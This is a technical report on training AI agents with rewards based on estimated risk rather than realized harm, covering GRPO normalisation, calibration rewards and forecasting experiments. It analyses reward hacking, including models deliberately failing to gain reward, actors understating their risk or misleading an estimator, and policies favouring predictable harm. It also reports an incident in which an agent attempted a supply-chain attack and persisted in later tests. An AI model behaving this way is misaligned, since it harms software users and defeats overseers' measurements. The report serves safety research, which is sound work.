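# Rewarding ex ante risk estimates instead of realized harms in AI training

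## What it means to reward risk taken instead of harm done

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Training changes the system's *policy*, the rule that sets how likely each action is in each situation. When a language model works as an agent, running commands, editing files or sending messages, the policy is the model itself, and an action can be one command or a whole plan.

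In AI training, the reward usually depends on the outcome of an action. This causes little trouble for a mathematics problem, since the same answer earns much the same mark every time. It causes more trouble when chance affects the outcome. An agent that acts recklessly but happens to cause no harm gets the full reward, while an agent that takes sensible precautions but meets a rare fault does not. One remedy is to base the reward on the risk an action carried when the agent chose it, regardless of what happened afterwards.

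People face the same choice when they judge one another. *Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?* (Tomasik, 2013) treats praise and blame as rewards in the reinforcement-learning sense. In one example, a girl kills fish by a quick method that goes wrong 1% of the time, and a botched attempt may be worse for the fish than being left to suffocate. If each success counts +1, each failure −1 and leaving the fish to suffocate 0, then after enough fish her learned value for the quick method hovers around 0.98, so she keeps using it without anyone having to estimate a probability. Another example is the Cuban Missile Crisis, which did not lead to war but easily could have. Nobody can rerun the crisis to average its outcomes, so Tomasik argued that judgement has to rest on the expected value of the decision when the leaders made it.

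### Comparing attempts within a group

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical problem-solving, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training language models. The model makes several attempts at each task, 64 per question in that paper, and each attempt receives a reward. The algorithm calculates an attempt's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an advantage as how much better an action is than the average in the same situation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

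The comparison is purely relative, so eight equally bad attempts all have an advantage of zero, and so do eight equally good ones.

### Two rewards for one act

An *outcome reward* is a training reward computed from what happened after an act, while an *ex ante reward* is computed from the risk the act carried when the system chose it. That risk is measured as *expected harm*, the sum over possible outcomes of each outcome's probability multiplied by the severity of its harm. Severity here means harm in absolute terms, though harm can also be measured relative to what another act would have caused. The *actor* is the model whose choices are being trained. The *estimator* supplies the risk estimate and may be the actor itself, another model, a simulator or a human.

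In a hypothetical example constructed for this report, an agent has to move a database's contents to a new system. If it skips the backup, the job is worth 1 but has a 2% chance of destroying the data, a loss of 100. If it makes a backup first, the job is worth 0.8 because the backup takes time, and for simplicity we assume there is no risk. Skipping the backup has an expected harm of 0.02 × 100 = 2, so its expected value is 1 − 2 = −1, compared with 0.8 for making the backup.

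Reckless migration is clearly the worse choice, but 98 in 100 reckless migrations end well and earn an outcome reward of 1, the highest possible. The probability that eight reckless attempts all end well is 0.98⁸, or about 85%. An ex ante reward based on the correct risk gives each of the eight −1, whether or not the data survived.

### Where the two rewards agree

Over many attempts, the two rewards nevertheless pull in the same direction. *Machine Learning* (2025), a set of lecture notes, derives the reason for the simplest case, a single decision. To raise expected reward, the algorithm samples actions, finds for each the parameter change that would make it more likely, and weights that change by the reward. The reward enters only as a weight, so in the long run only its average for each action matters:

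average of (outcome reward × change) = average of (expected outcome reward given the action × change)

For the reckless migration, the expected outcome reward is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−99) = −1, which equals the ex ante reward. The outcome reward is therefore noisy but unbiased, provided that every harm is observed during training and attributed to the act that caused it.

The outcome reward for skipping the backup has a standard deviation of 14, while the average rewards of the two choices differ by only 1.8. Reducing the standard error of the average to half that difference takes about 240 migrations without a backup, about five of which would lose the database. According to the lecture notes, large rewards increase the variance of the update. Large penalties do too, so the most severe harms produce the noisiest training signal even though they matter most.

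Subtracting the group average leaves the agreement intact. Dividing by the standard deviation does not, and this matters because GRPO in its original form does both. Suppose that four attempts in a group of eight skip the backup and four make one. The average advantage of the reckless four is then, in expectation:

| Comparison within the group | Outcome reward | Ex ante reward |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average | −0.9 | −0.9 |
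| Subtract the average, then divide by the standard deviation | about +0.9 | −1 |

The lower left cell has the wrong sign, so training would favour skipping the backup. About 92% of such groups contain no loss. In these groups, rewards differ by only 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so dividing by it magnifies the small edge of the reckless attempts tenfold. When a loss does occur, it raises the standard deviation to about 33, which shrinks the penalty for that loss. In a group of eight, no attempt can score below −2.65 on this scale, so a loss of 100 is penalised almost as much as a loss of a million. Larger groups help, but with 32 attempts of each kind, the reckless ones still score about +0.46.

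*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains that dividing by a small spread inflates the advantages in groups where nearly every attempt got the same result. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a variant called Dr. GRPO, which drops the division and also changes how the algorithm treats the length of an answer. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that comparing each attempt with the average of the others gives the same advantages as dropping the division, up to a constant factor. The Dr. GRPO experiments trained a small model on mathematics questions and found that its wrong answers became substantially shorter. They involved no risky acts, so the reversed sign in the migration example is derived from the formula, not measured. Still, it means that someone worried about lucky recklessness has to fix both the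 reward and the normalisation, and fixing the normalisation takes much less work.

Neither reward teaches the policy to make a backup when all eight attempts skip it. Under the ex ante reward, they all receive −1, so the advantages are all zero. Under the outcome reward, the advantages are also all zero 85% of the time, because all eight attempts receive 1. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls groups that produce no update "silent". In the remaining 15%, the outcome reward favours the lucky reckless attempts over the unlucky ones, although they took the same risk. It therefore reinforces whatever else set the lucky attempts apart, such as a turn of phrase or the order of two harmless commands. Tomasik describes the human counterpart as superstition and gives the example of someone who comes to believe that a green shirt improves test scores. An ex ante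 reward removes that false lesson, but it cannot teach a policy to make backups if the policy never tries making one.

### The price of an estimate

An ex ante reward removes luck by relying on a risk estimator. If the estimator is wrong, its error directly shifts the reward in the same direction on every attempt.

In the migration example, the reward for skipping the backup is 1 − 100*q*, where *q* is the estimated probability of loss. This exceeds 0.8, the reward for the careful route, when *q* is below 0.002. If the estimator puts the risk at 0.001, the reckless route always gets 0.9. More training then makes the agent more reliably reckless, and the training curves look excellent because there is no noise in them. An error in estimating severity can have the same effect. If the estimator correctly puts the probability at 2% but values the loss below 10, skipping the backup again gets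 the higher reward.

An estimate can be useful without being accurate, though. If it puts the risk at 1%, half the true value, the reckless route gets a reward of 0, which is off by 1 but still well below 0.8. Averaging realized outcomes takes about 200 reckless attempts to reach the same precision. A rough estimate can therefore be more useful than the outcomes of many attempts, as long as it ranks the acts correctly.

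Two papers from 2018 show the trade between noise and bias from opposite ends, for rewards in general and not for harm. *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) replaced the sampled reward with a learned estimate of it, in order to reduce the variance that noisy rewards pass on to later stages of learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) instead built a substitute reward that is correct on average when one knows how the noise corrupts the true one, and accepted higher variance and slower learning in return. (A third option keeps the outcome and uses the estimate only as a baseline to steady it.)

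An actor that supplies its own risk estimate, and gets more reward when the estimate is lower, also has an incentive to underestimate the risk. Tomasik notes that judging by expected value invites "cheating", meaning adjusting one's beliefs until they favour the act one already prefers. Lowering the estimate to gain reward is *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

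### Checking a stated probability

One defence is to score the estimates themselves. A *stated harm probability* is the probability a model gives that an act will cause a specified harm. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, about 2% of the acts to which it assigns a 2% probability of harm will cause that harm.

Calibration alone doesn't ensure that the careful act earns the higher reward. Suppose half of all migrations skip the backup, 1% of all migrations end in a loss, and the estimator gives every migration a 1% chance of loss. The estimator is perfectly calibrated, but the ex ante reward is 1 − 1 = 0 for skipping the backup and 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 for making one, so skipping it earns more. Any risk estimate that is the same for both acts cancels out of the comparison, as does any error that is the same for both.

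A *proper scoring rule* asks for more. It is a score for probability forecasts whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true belief. The standard example is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the harm occurred and 0 if it did not; lower is better. If the forecaster believes the probability is *p* and states *q*, the expected score is

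*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term does not depend on *q*, and the squared term is smallest when *q* = *p*, so honesty is the best report.

The Brier score gives an honest forecast of a rare harm only a slight advantage over one that is too low. For the reckless migration, an honest forecast of 0.02 has an expected score of 0.0196, and an understated forecast of 0.001 has one of about 0.01996. The gap is less than 2% of the score, even though the lower forecast reverses the choice of action. In the 98% of cases where nothing goes wrong, the understated forecast gets the better score. The scoring rule also depends on outcomes, so rare harms make it noisy in the same way as a reward based on realized harms.

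### When outcomes cannot serve

When a harm is common, visible and bearable, there is a good case for continuing to base rewards on outcomes and collecting more of them. The case weakens as the harm becomes rarer. If the reckless migration instead has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a loss of 20,000, the expected harm is still 2. But a thousand reckless attempts would all end well about 90% of the time, and the number of attempts needed would rise from the earlier 240 to roughly 49,000.

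Delay and poor detection make the outcome reward biased as well as noisy. If corrupted data comes to light a year after the migration, the training run has already rewarded the agent for a success. If the training process records only a fraction *f* of the losses, the average reward for skipping the backup is 1 − 2*f*, which exceeds 0.8 when *f* is below 0.1. Missing nine in ten losses is therefore as harmful as estimating the risk at a tenth of its true value.

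Some harms are too serious to allow even once in training, but an agent rewarded on outcomes can learn to avoid them only if some of them happen.

An act can also be dangerous without causing harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, describes in its *Incident Report* (2026) test runs from July 2026 in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and the project's maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. The outcome depended partly on chance, since a student had warned the maintainer about the code, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). A reward that counted only realized harm would not have penalized the agent.

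The follow-up to that incident also shows that knowing about a risk does not ensure that a model will avoid it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, resumed the task of the agent, Anthropic's Mythos 5, from just before it submitted the code. A simulator answered its commands so that nothing reached the internet. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the agent's summary of its own work, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With more additions, the model more often said correctly, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. It still attacked in every sample they observed, even with all 16 additions. This was not a training experiment, since it tested a finished model, but the result counts against relying on rewards for accurate statements about risk to make a model act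 carefully.

Four kinds of methods are meant to make the reward reflect risk. In scoring methods, the model states a probability of harm and is rewarded under a proper scoring rule once the outcome is known. Simulation methods compute expected harm by running the act forward many times, in a hand-built simulator or in a *world model*, a learned model that predicts what follows from an action. Replay methods rerun a recorded decision, sometimes with a different action, to separate the effect of the choice from the effect of chance. In grading methods, a human or a model judges how the agent handled the risk, often with a *rubric reward*, which adds up points from a checklist of criteria such as whether the agent made a backup before it touched the data. Many of the experiments on these methods measured accuracy, user satisfaction or game scores, so applying their results to harm requires extrapolation.

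## Scoring a language model's stated probabilities during training

Training a model with a scoring rule requires many forecasts whose outcomes soon become known. Question answering provides these easily, because the trainer can check each answer as soon as the model gives it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) includes a proper scoring rule in the reward for this kind of task. Its method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), scores a model's confidence in its own answers. None of the paper's experiments involves harm, but anyone who wanted honest harm probabilities from a language model would probably train for them in much the same way.

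### Correctness minus the Brier score

The usual reward in this field is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a sound derivation, and a model that admits doubt gains nothing by it. Under RLCR the model writes out its reasoning, then an answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and finally a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

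reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

An answer given with full confidence earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. An answer with a stated confidence of 0.5 earns 0.75 if it is right and −0.25 if it is wrong. A wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

A model can't increase its expected reward by deliberately answering nonsense and correctly predicting that the answer is wrong, as in that last case, even though doing so gives it a perfect Brier score. Damani and colleagues proved that the honest confidence maximizes the expected reward for any given answer, and that among honestly reported answers, the one most likely to be correct has the highest expected reward. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states *q* = *p*, the expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*), so the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which rises from 0 to 1 as *p* does. If a model replaces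 an answer that has a 30% chance of being right with one that is certain to be wrong, its expected reward falls by 0.09.

The proof requires a scoring rule with bounded penalties. The reward can be written more generally as λ*c* − *S*(*q*, *c*), where λ is the bonus for a correct answer and *S* is the penalty from the scoring rule. As the chance *p* of being right rises, the model receives λ more often, but it also receives the penalty for a right answer more often and the penalty for a wrong answer less often. At low confidence, the penalty for a right answer is the larger of the two. To offset this, λ must be at least as large as the greatest possible value of *S*(*p*, 1) − *S*(*p*, 0). For the Brier score this difference is (1 − *p*)² − *p*² = 1 − 2*p*, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, sets the penalty at minus the logarithm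 of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. For this score the difference grows without limit as *p* approaches 0, so no finite bonus is enough.

Damani and colleagues built a toy task to test whether a model would learn to exploit the loophole. The model sees up to five draws from a distribution over five options and either predicts the next draw or outputs −1, an invalid answer, with confidence 0. With the logarithmic score, the model learned to output −1 nearly every time, which gave it perfect calibration and an accuracy of zero. With the Brier score, it made real predictions and got 34.4% of them right. On ordinary factual questions, the model trained with the logarithmic score did not fail this way, and its accuracy was 59.5%, slightly below RLCR's 62.1%.

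### How much calibration improved

In the main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using GRPO with 32 attempts per question. They left out the division by the standard deviation, which reversed the sign in the migration example. One run used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs for a third of the questions and both for another third, so the model often lacked the information needed to answer. A second run used 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. For comparison, they trained the same model on correctness alone and then asked it for its confidence.

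The main measure is *calibration error*. It sorts answers into ten bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin.

| | Before training | Correctness only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
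| Mathematics: accuracy | 56.1% | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Mathematics: calibration error | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Six unfamiliar datasets: accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Six unfamiliar datasets: calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The figures for unfamiliar datasets come from the models trained on HotpotQA. The 0.9-point loss in accuracy on HotpotQA is well within the margin of error of about 3 points. Most of the gain in calibration seems to come from the reward, not the instruction to reflect. When the correctness-only model got the same instruction to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model's error was just 0.09 even when it was told to skip the analysis.

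A calibrated estimator can still be useless, like the one that gave every migration a 1% risk, so stated probabilities should also help distinguish good answers from bad ones. Given a random right answer and a random wrong answer from HotpotQA, the RLCR model assigns higher confidence to the right one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for the correctness-only model, which puts nearly all its confidence scores between 0.9 and 1. This is a real improvement, but the RLCR model's scores are still a weak basis for choosing between two acts.

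The results on unfamiliar tasks are less reassuring than the average error of 0.21 suggests. RLCR's error was only 0.06 on TriviaQA, but it was 0.34 on SimpleQA, which consists of obscure facts and where it got 12% right. On CommonsenseQA, where it got 91% right, its error was 0.30, worse than the correctness-only model's 0.09 and the untrained model's 0.00. Damani and colleagues attribute the correctness-only model's low error to coincidence, since a model that is always confident will look calibrated on an easy test. That seems right, but it doesn't explain RLCR's error. Because RLCR got 91% of the CommonsenseQA questions right, most of its error there must come from stating too little confidence, while most of its error on SimpleQA must come from stating too much. Its stated probabilities apparently stayed too close to the middle when the task became much easier or much harder. If harm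 forecasts behaved the same way, an agent would overestimate the risk of harm in settings where harm is far rarer than in training, and underestimate it where harm is far more common.

The gain also varied with the starting model. The same recipe cut the error on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, another open model, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for the newer Qwen3-8B.

### When a deliberate wrong answer pays

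RLCR is one of many ways to combine correctness and confidence in a reward. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which combinations resist hacking. The paper describes a reward scheme as a pair of functions, where a correct answer with confidence *q* earns *f*(*q*) and a wrong one earns *g*(*q*). It defines a scheme as resistant to hacking if honest confidence is always the best report and an honest model's expected reward never falls as its chance of being right rises.

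They proved that two conditions are together necessary and sufficient. The first concerns slopes: for some function *m*(*q*) that is never negative,

*f*′(*q*) = (1 − *q*) *m*(*q*) and *g*′(*q*) = −*q* *m*(*q*)

A model that slightly raises its stated confidence gains at the rate *f*′ if it is right and loses at the rate −*g*′ if it is wrong. Under the formula, the expected gain and loss cancel exactly when *q* equals the true probability, so the model has no reason to state a different confidence. The second condition, *f*(0) ≥ *g*(0), requires a right answer to earn at least as much as a wrong one even when the model has no confidence in it. Checking this at zero is enough because *f* never falls and *g* never rises as confidence increases.

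If the Brier score is given a weight *k*, then *f*(*q*) = 1 − *k*(1 − *q*)² and *g*(*q*) = −*kq*². At zero confidence, the right answer earns 1 − *k* and the wrong one earns 0, so the scheme is safe only for *k* up to 1. RLCR uses *k* = 1, the largest safe value. At *k* = 2, an honest model with probability *p* of being right expects *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*) = *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. If the model has a 40% chance of being right, an honest attempt earns −0.08 on average, while writing "Unknown" with confidence 0 earns 0. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. They note that it can be hard to notice because a model may give up only on the harder questions while its overall accuracy still rises during training.

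In their main experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a smaller model in the same family, on four datasets with a range of schemes. The table shows percentage accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions. In the modified HotpotQA, easy questions include both of the needed paragraphs, medium questions include one, and hard questions include neither.

| Reward in training | Modified HotpotQA | DeepMath-103K | BigMath |
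|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 / 42.5 / 21.0 | 53.1 / 39.4 / 41.9 | 95.4 / 75.5 / 32.3 |
| Correctness minus Brier (*k* = 1) | 63.2 / 41.8 / 20.3 | 51.1 / 38.0 / 39.8 | 95.3 / 74.8 / 31.2 |
| Correctness minus twice Brier (*k* = 2) | 53.0 / 23.2 / 9.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 95.3 / 75.2 / 31.9 |
| Brier score alone | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |

With the Brier score alone, the model stopped answering correctly altogether. With *k* = 2, the outcome depended on the dataset. On the modified HotpotQA, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as expected if the model gives up where its chances are poor. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, it gave up on every question, including the easy ones, where training on correctness alone had reached 53% accuracy. On BigMath almost nothing changed, although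 the model's chance of answering a hard question correctly averaged about one in three, well inside the range where failing deliberately gives a higher expected reward.

So an incentive to fail on purpose is not enough to predict that a model will learn to do it, and Tan and colleagues leave open when the hacking begins. A safe scheme also doesn't guarantee good results. They tested a scheme that meets both conditions and punishes overconfidence very heavily. Accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems was 33% under this scheme, compared with 53% when only correctness was rewarded. The theorem describes the best policy, but training may not reach it.

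### Predictable harm can outscore a modest risk

Neither paper discusses harm, but the same algebra applies to it. Let *h* be 1 if an act causes a specified harm and 0 otherwise, let *p* be the true probability of harm, and let *q* be the probability the actor states. Suppose first that the actor's reward is only its forecasting score, −(*q* − *h*)². An honest actor states *q* = *p*, so its expected reward is −*p*(1 − *p*). This is −0.16 for an act with a 20% risk of harm, but 0 for an act that is certain to cause harm, the same as for a safe one. An actor with no fully safe option would do best to cause the harm and forecast it, which is the counterpart of answering "Unknown" with confidence 0.

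The obvious repair is to subtract a penalty *L* whenever the harm occurs, so that the reward becomes −*Lh* − (*q* − *h*)². The expected reward of an honest actor is now −*Lp* − *p*(1 − *p*):

| True risk of the act | *L* = 0 | *L* = 0.5 | *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.16 | −0.26 | −0.36 |
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.75 |
| 90% | −0.09 | −0.54 | −0.99 |
| 100% | 0 | −0.50 | −1.00 |

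With a penalty of *L* = 0.5, certain harm still scores better (−0.50) than a 90% risk of harm (−0.54). In general, it scores better than any risk between *L* and 1, so the problem disappears only when *L* is at least 1. This is the same condition that Tan and colleagues give, with "no harm" in place of "correct answer". A penalty of *L* with an unweighted Brier score is equivalent to a Brier weight of *k* = 1/*L*, which is safe when *k* is at most 1.

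This flaw is easy to avoid for serious harms. In the migration example, the loss counts as 100, so a penalty on that scale is a hundred times the threshold. The flaw is a danger when the reward keeps every component small to keep training stable, or gives forecasting a large weight because the trainer cares about calibration.

Even at *L* = 1, where the reward ranks acts correctly, the penalty isn't proportional to the added risk. An honest actor loses 0.19 by going from no risk to a 10% risk, but only 0.01 by going from a 90% risk to certain harm. If the riskier act also gets the task done faster, a loss of 0.01 may not deter it. A larger *L* also makes this distortion relatively smaller.

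A more basic objection is that −*Lh* is an outcome reward, so a version of RLCR for harm would produce honest forecasts but leave the actor's own incentives as noisy as before. The penalty has to depend on the estimate to remove the effect of luck.

### An actor that sets its own penalty

Suppose, then, that the actor pays for the risk it states, and that a scoring rule with weight *k* is there to keep the statement honest:

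reward = −*Lq* − *k*(*q* − *h*)²

Its expected value is −*Lq* − *k*(*q* − *p*)² − *kp*(1 − *p*). Lowering *q* slightly below *p* saves *L* per unit, while the cost in forecasting score is at first close to nothing, because the squared term is flat around its minimum. The best report is therefore

*q* = *p* − *L*/(2*k*)

or zero if that would be negative. With *L* = 0.5 and *k* = 1, the actor shades every report by 0.25, so it reports a true 30% risk as 5% and anything up to 25% as no risk at all. An honest 30% would earn −0.36 on average and the understated 5% earns about −0.30. The scoring rule is still proper taken by itself. The total reward isn't, because a second term also depends on the report.

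A trainer who knows *L* and *k* could add the 0.25 back. This works for risks above 25% if the actor has learned the optimal amount of shading. But the actor reports all lower risks as zero, so the trainer can't recover the original estimates, and most risks worth worrying about are well below 25%.

Raising *k* reduces the shading but brings back the preference for predictable harm. That preference goes away only if *L* is at least *k*, by the same calculation as before. The shading *L*/(2*k*) is then at least one half, and the actor reports zero for every risk up to 50%, so no choice of the two weights avoids both problems.

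In the migration example, skipping the backup carries a 2% risk of a loss of 100, so *L* = 100.

- With *k* = 1, the actor reports zero risk and pays only 1 when the data is lost. Skipping the backup is then worth 1 − 0.02 = 0.98 on average, more than the 0.8 for making one, so the actor skips it.
- With *k* = 100, the actor still reports zero, but now pays 100 for each loss. It makes the right choice, though the penalty has turned back into a plain outcome reward and the forecast contributes nothing.
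- With *k* = 50,000, the shading shrinks to a tenth of a percentage point and the actor reports 1.9%. But the forecasting term now dominates everything: skipping the backup is worth about −981, and deliberately destroying the database, with a confident forecast that it will be lost, is worth about −100.

In the last case, making a backup would still be the best choice, at 0.8. An actor that couldn't make one would do better to destroy the data than to take a 2% chance of losing it.

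### Separating the estimator from the actor

The natural fix is to use separate systems for estimating harm and for acting. The estimator receives −(*q* − *h*)². It can't influence which act the actor takes, so *p* is fixed and the estimator maximizes its expected reward by reporting *q* = *p*. The actor receives −*Lq*, where *q* comes from the estimator. In theory, this solves both problems from the previous calculation, because the actor can't report a lower *q* and no longer has a forecasting score to improve by making harm predictable.

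Some of the confidence experiments already separate answering from estimating confidence, and calibration looks only modestly worse as a result. Damani and colleagues further trained the correctness-only model on the Brier score alone. When the training updates covered everything the model wrote, accuracy fell to zero. When they covered only the analysis and the confidence, not the reasoning or the answer, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and calibration error fell to 0.08. They also trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to judge the first one's answers. Its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on unfamiliar datasets, compared with 0.03 and 0.21 for RLCR. On mathematics the two tied at 0.10, and the separate judge was better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

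*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning and narrows the training target even further, to the stated confidence alone. The method takes the probability that a model gives to each possible confidence from 0 to 100%, computes the squared error that each confidence would incur, and trains on the average of those errors, weighted by the probabilities. On HotpotQA, this cut the calibration error of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.48 to 0.04, but that of Qwen2.5-7B only from 0.63 to 0.42. Separating the roles removes a motive for misreporting, but the resulting model may still be a poor estimator.

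Even when the estimator is separate from the actor, the actor can still influence the estimate through whatever the estimator reads. An agent penalised for estimated risk can choose a safer act, or it can describe the same act more reassuringly, split it into steps that look harmless, or leave out a detail that would have raised the estimate. Masking parts of a single model's output gives little protection against this. It stops the penalty from training the confidence figure directly, but if the actor's reward includes that figure, training will still favour reasoning and plans that lead to a low one.

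A separate model is better protected, though perhaps not by much if it is weaker than the actor. Damani and colleagues trained judges of three sizes, either on plain solutions or on RLCR outputs that included the solver's analysis of its own uncertainty. The largest judges, which were the same size as the solver, did about equally well with or without the analysis, while the smaller ones did better with it. A small estimator apparently relies on the actor's account of what might go wrong, which helps as long as that account is honest. Nothing in the experiment gave the solver a reason to distort its analysis, but a penalty based on the estimate would give the actor one.

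A fixed estimator has learned only from acts that the actor used to take. As training continues, the actor moves towards acts with low risk estimates, and some of those estimates are wrongly low. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR may generalize well partly because the model's confidence has to adjust as its performance changes during training. If so, a separate estimator would need fresh outcomes from the current actor throughout training, and these arrive slowly when the harm is rare.

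Stated probabilities may also be too imprecise for small risks. RLCR's calibration error on HotpotQA, 0.03, is larger than the entire 2% risk in the migration example. The comparison is a little unfair because most of those forecasts were nowhere near zero, but it gives a rough idea of the gap. Tan and colleagues had the model state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, and the lowest probability it could express was about 0.5%, which is above the 0.2% at which the choice in the migration example flips.

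A separate estimator at least lets the trainer choose how to score it. The Brier score penalizes an overstatement and an equal understatement alike, but understating harm is usually the worse mistake. Tan and colleagues tested a range of proper schemes that penalize one direction more than the other, including the harsh scheme that reduced accuracy on DeepMath, and the trained models' confidence mostly shifted accordingly. If *q* is the stated probability of harm, applying the harsh scheme to the probability of no harm gives a score of 1 − *q* when no harm occurs and 1 − *q* + ln *q* when it does. Understating a true risk of 2% as 0.1% then lowers the average score by 0.041, compared with 0.0004 under the Brier score. All of that loss comes from the 2% of cases where harm occurs, so the estimator can learn from the difference only if its training includes such cases.

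Finally, the model would have to give its estimate earlier. In RLCR, the model states its confidence after it has given its answer, when the number can no longer affect the choice. A harm estimate is most useful before the act, when the actor can still choose something else. But if the estimate decides whether the act goes ahead, it can affect the probability of harm, so *p* is no longer fixed.

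## Forecasting real events, with the score paid when the outcome arrives

Forecasts of public events mostly avoid this problem, because a language model's forecast of an election doesn't change the result. Prediction markets also supply many such events. On Polymarket, for example, people bet money on yes-or-no questions, and the price of a bet serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability. Once a question resolves, a trainer can score any forecast made before then.

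Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained an open reasoning model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 Polymarket questions. For each question, they picked a random date while betting was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model stated a probability, and its reward was the negative Brier score. Unlike RLCR's reward, this one needs no bonus for correctness, because the model can't switch to an event that is easier to predict.

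Turtel and colleagues trained the model on each question only once, in chronological order, because repeated passes led to severe overfitting. They tested it on 1,265 questions whose forecast dates fell after the last training question had resolved. They also used another model to flag questions whose headlines gave away later information, and removed those questions.

Some answers contained no usable probability. In training, these received a "strict" Brier score of 1, the worst possible, which gave the model a reason to always answer. In testing, they received a "soft" score of 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%. This penalty is mild for ordinary questions but large for rare harms. If a harm has a probability of 0.1%, an honest forecast has an expected score of about 0.001, so one missing answer would count as much as 250 such forecasts.

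The trained models in the table also learned from 100,000 automatically generated questions. The ReMax training algorithm subtracts a learned baseline from the reward. Modified GRPO, like Dr. GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Forecaster | Soft Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Same model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
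| Modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The ReMax forecasts were significantly more accurate than those of o1, a much larger model and a leading one at the time. Modified GRPO's lead over o1 was nearly as large but not statistically significant. Forecasts from both training methods were still much less accurate than the market's.

### Waiting a day for the reward

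In this set-up, the researchers collect the evidence for questions that have already resolved, so the model never learns to look for it. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on events that hadn't happened yet and let them search the web. At 20:00 each day, their system selects 500 yes-or-no questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a given range. The agent makes four attempts at each question, and the system stores its searches, reasoning and forecasts. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the outcomes, gives each stored attempt its negative Brier score as a reward and updates the model with GRPO.

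Han and colleagues trained three open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days. They then tested nine versions of each, one from before training and one from each day, on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose from one version to the next, while Brier scores and calibration errors fell. All versions answered on the same day, so an easy batch of questions can't explain the trend. However, the agents could visit prediction markets, and some of the gain may come from learning to look up the crowd's odds. That skill wouldn't help an agent estimate the risk that its next command will destroy a database, because nobody publishes odds on that.

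On average, the system discarded 35.65% of questions because they had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time. This mostly wastes data when the questions are about temperatures, but it would make estimates of harm too low if losses took longer to come to light than clean migrations, much as undetected losses bias an outcome reward.

### Why forecasts drift towards 0% and 100%

A proper scoring rule should teach honest probabilities, but when Turtel and colleagues trained a model with plain GRPO, it put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. In one case, the model reasoned that an event was almost impossible and then gave it a probability of 0.000. When they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the share of extreme forecasts was 7.9%, although some answers now contained gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. Penalties for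 such text reduced the problem in training on the larger dataset, where 13.1% of forecasts were extreme.

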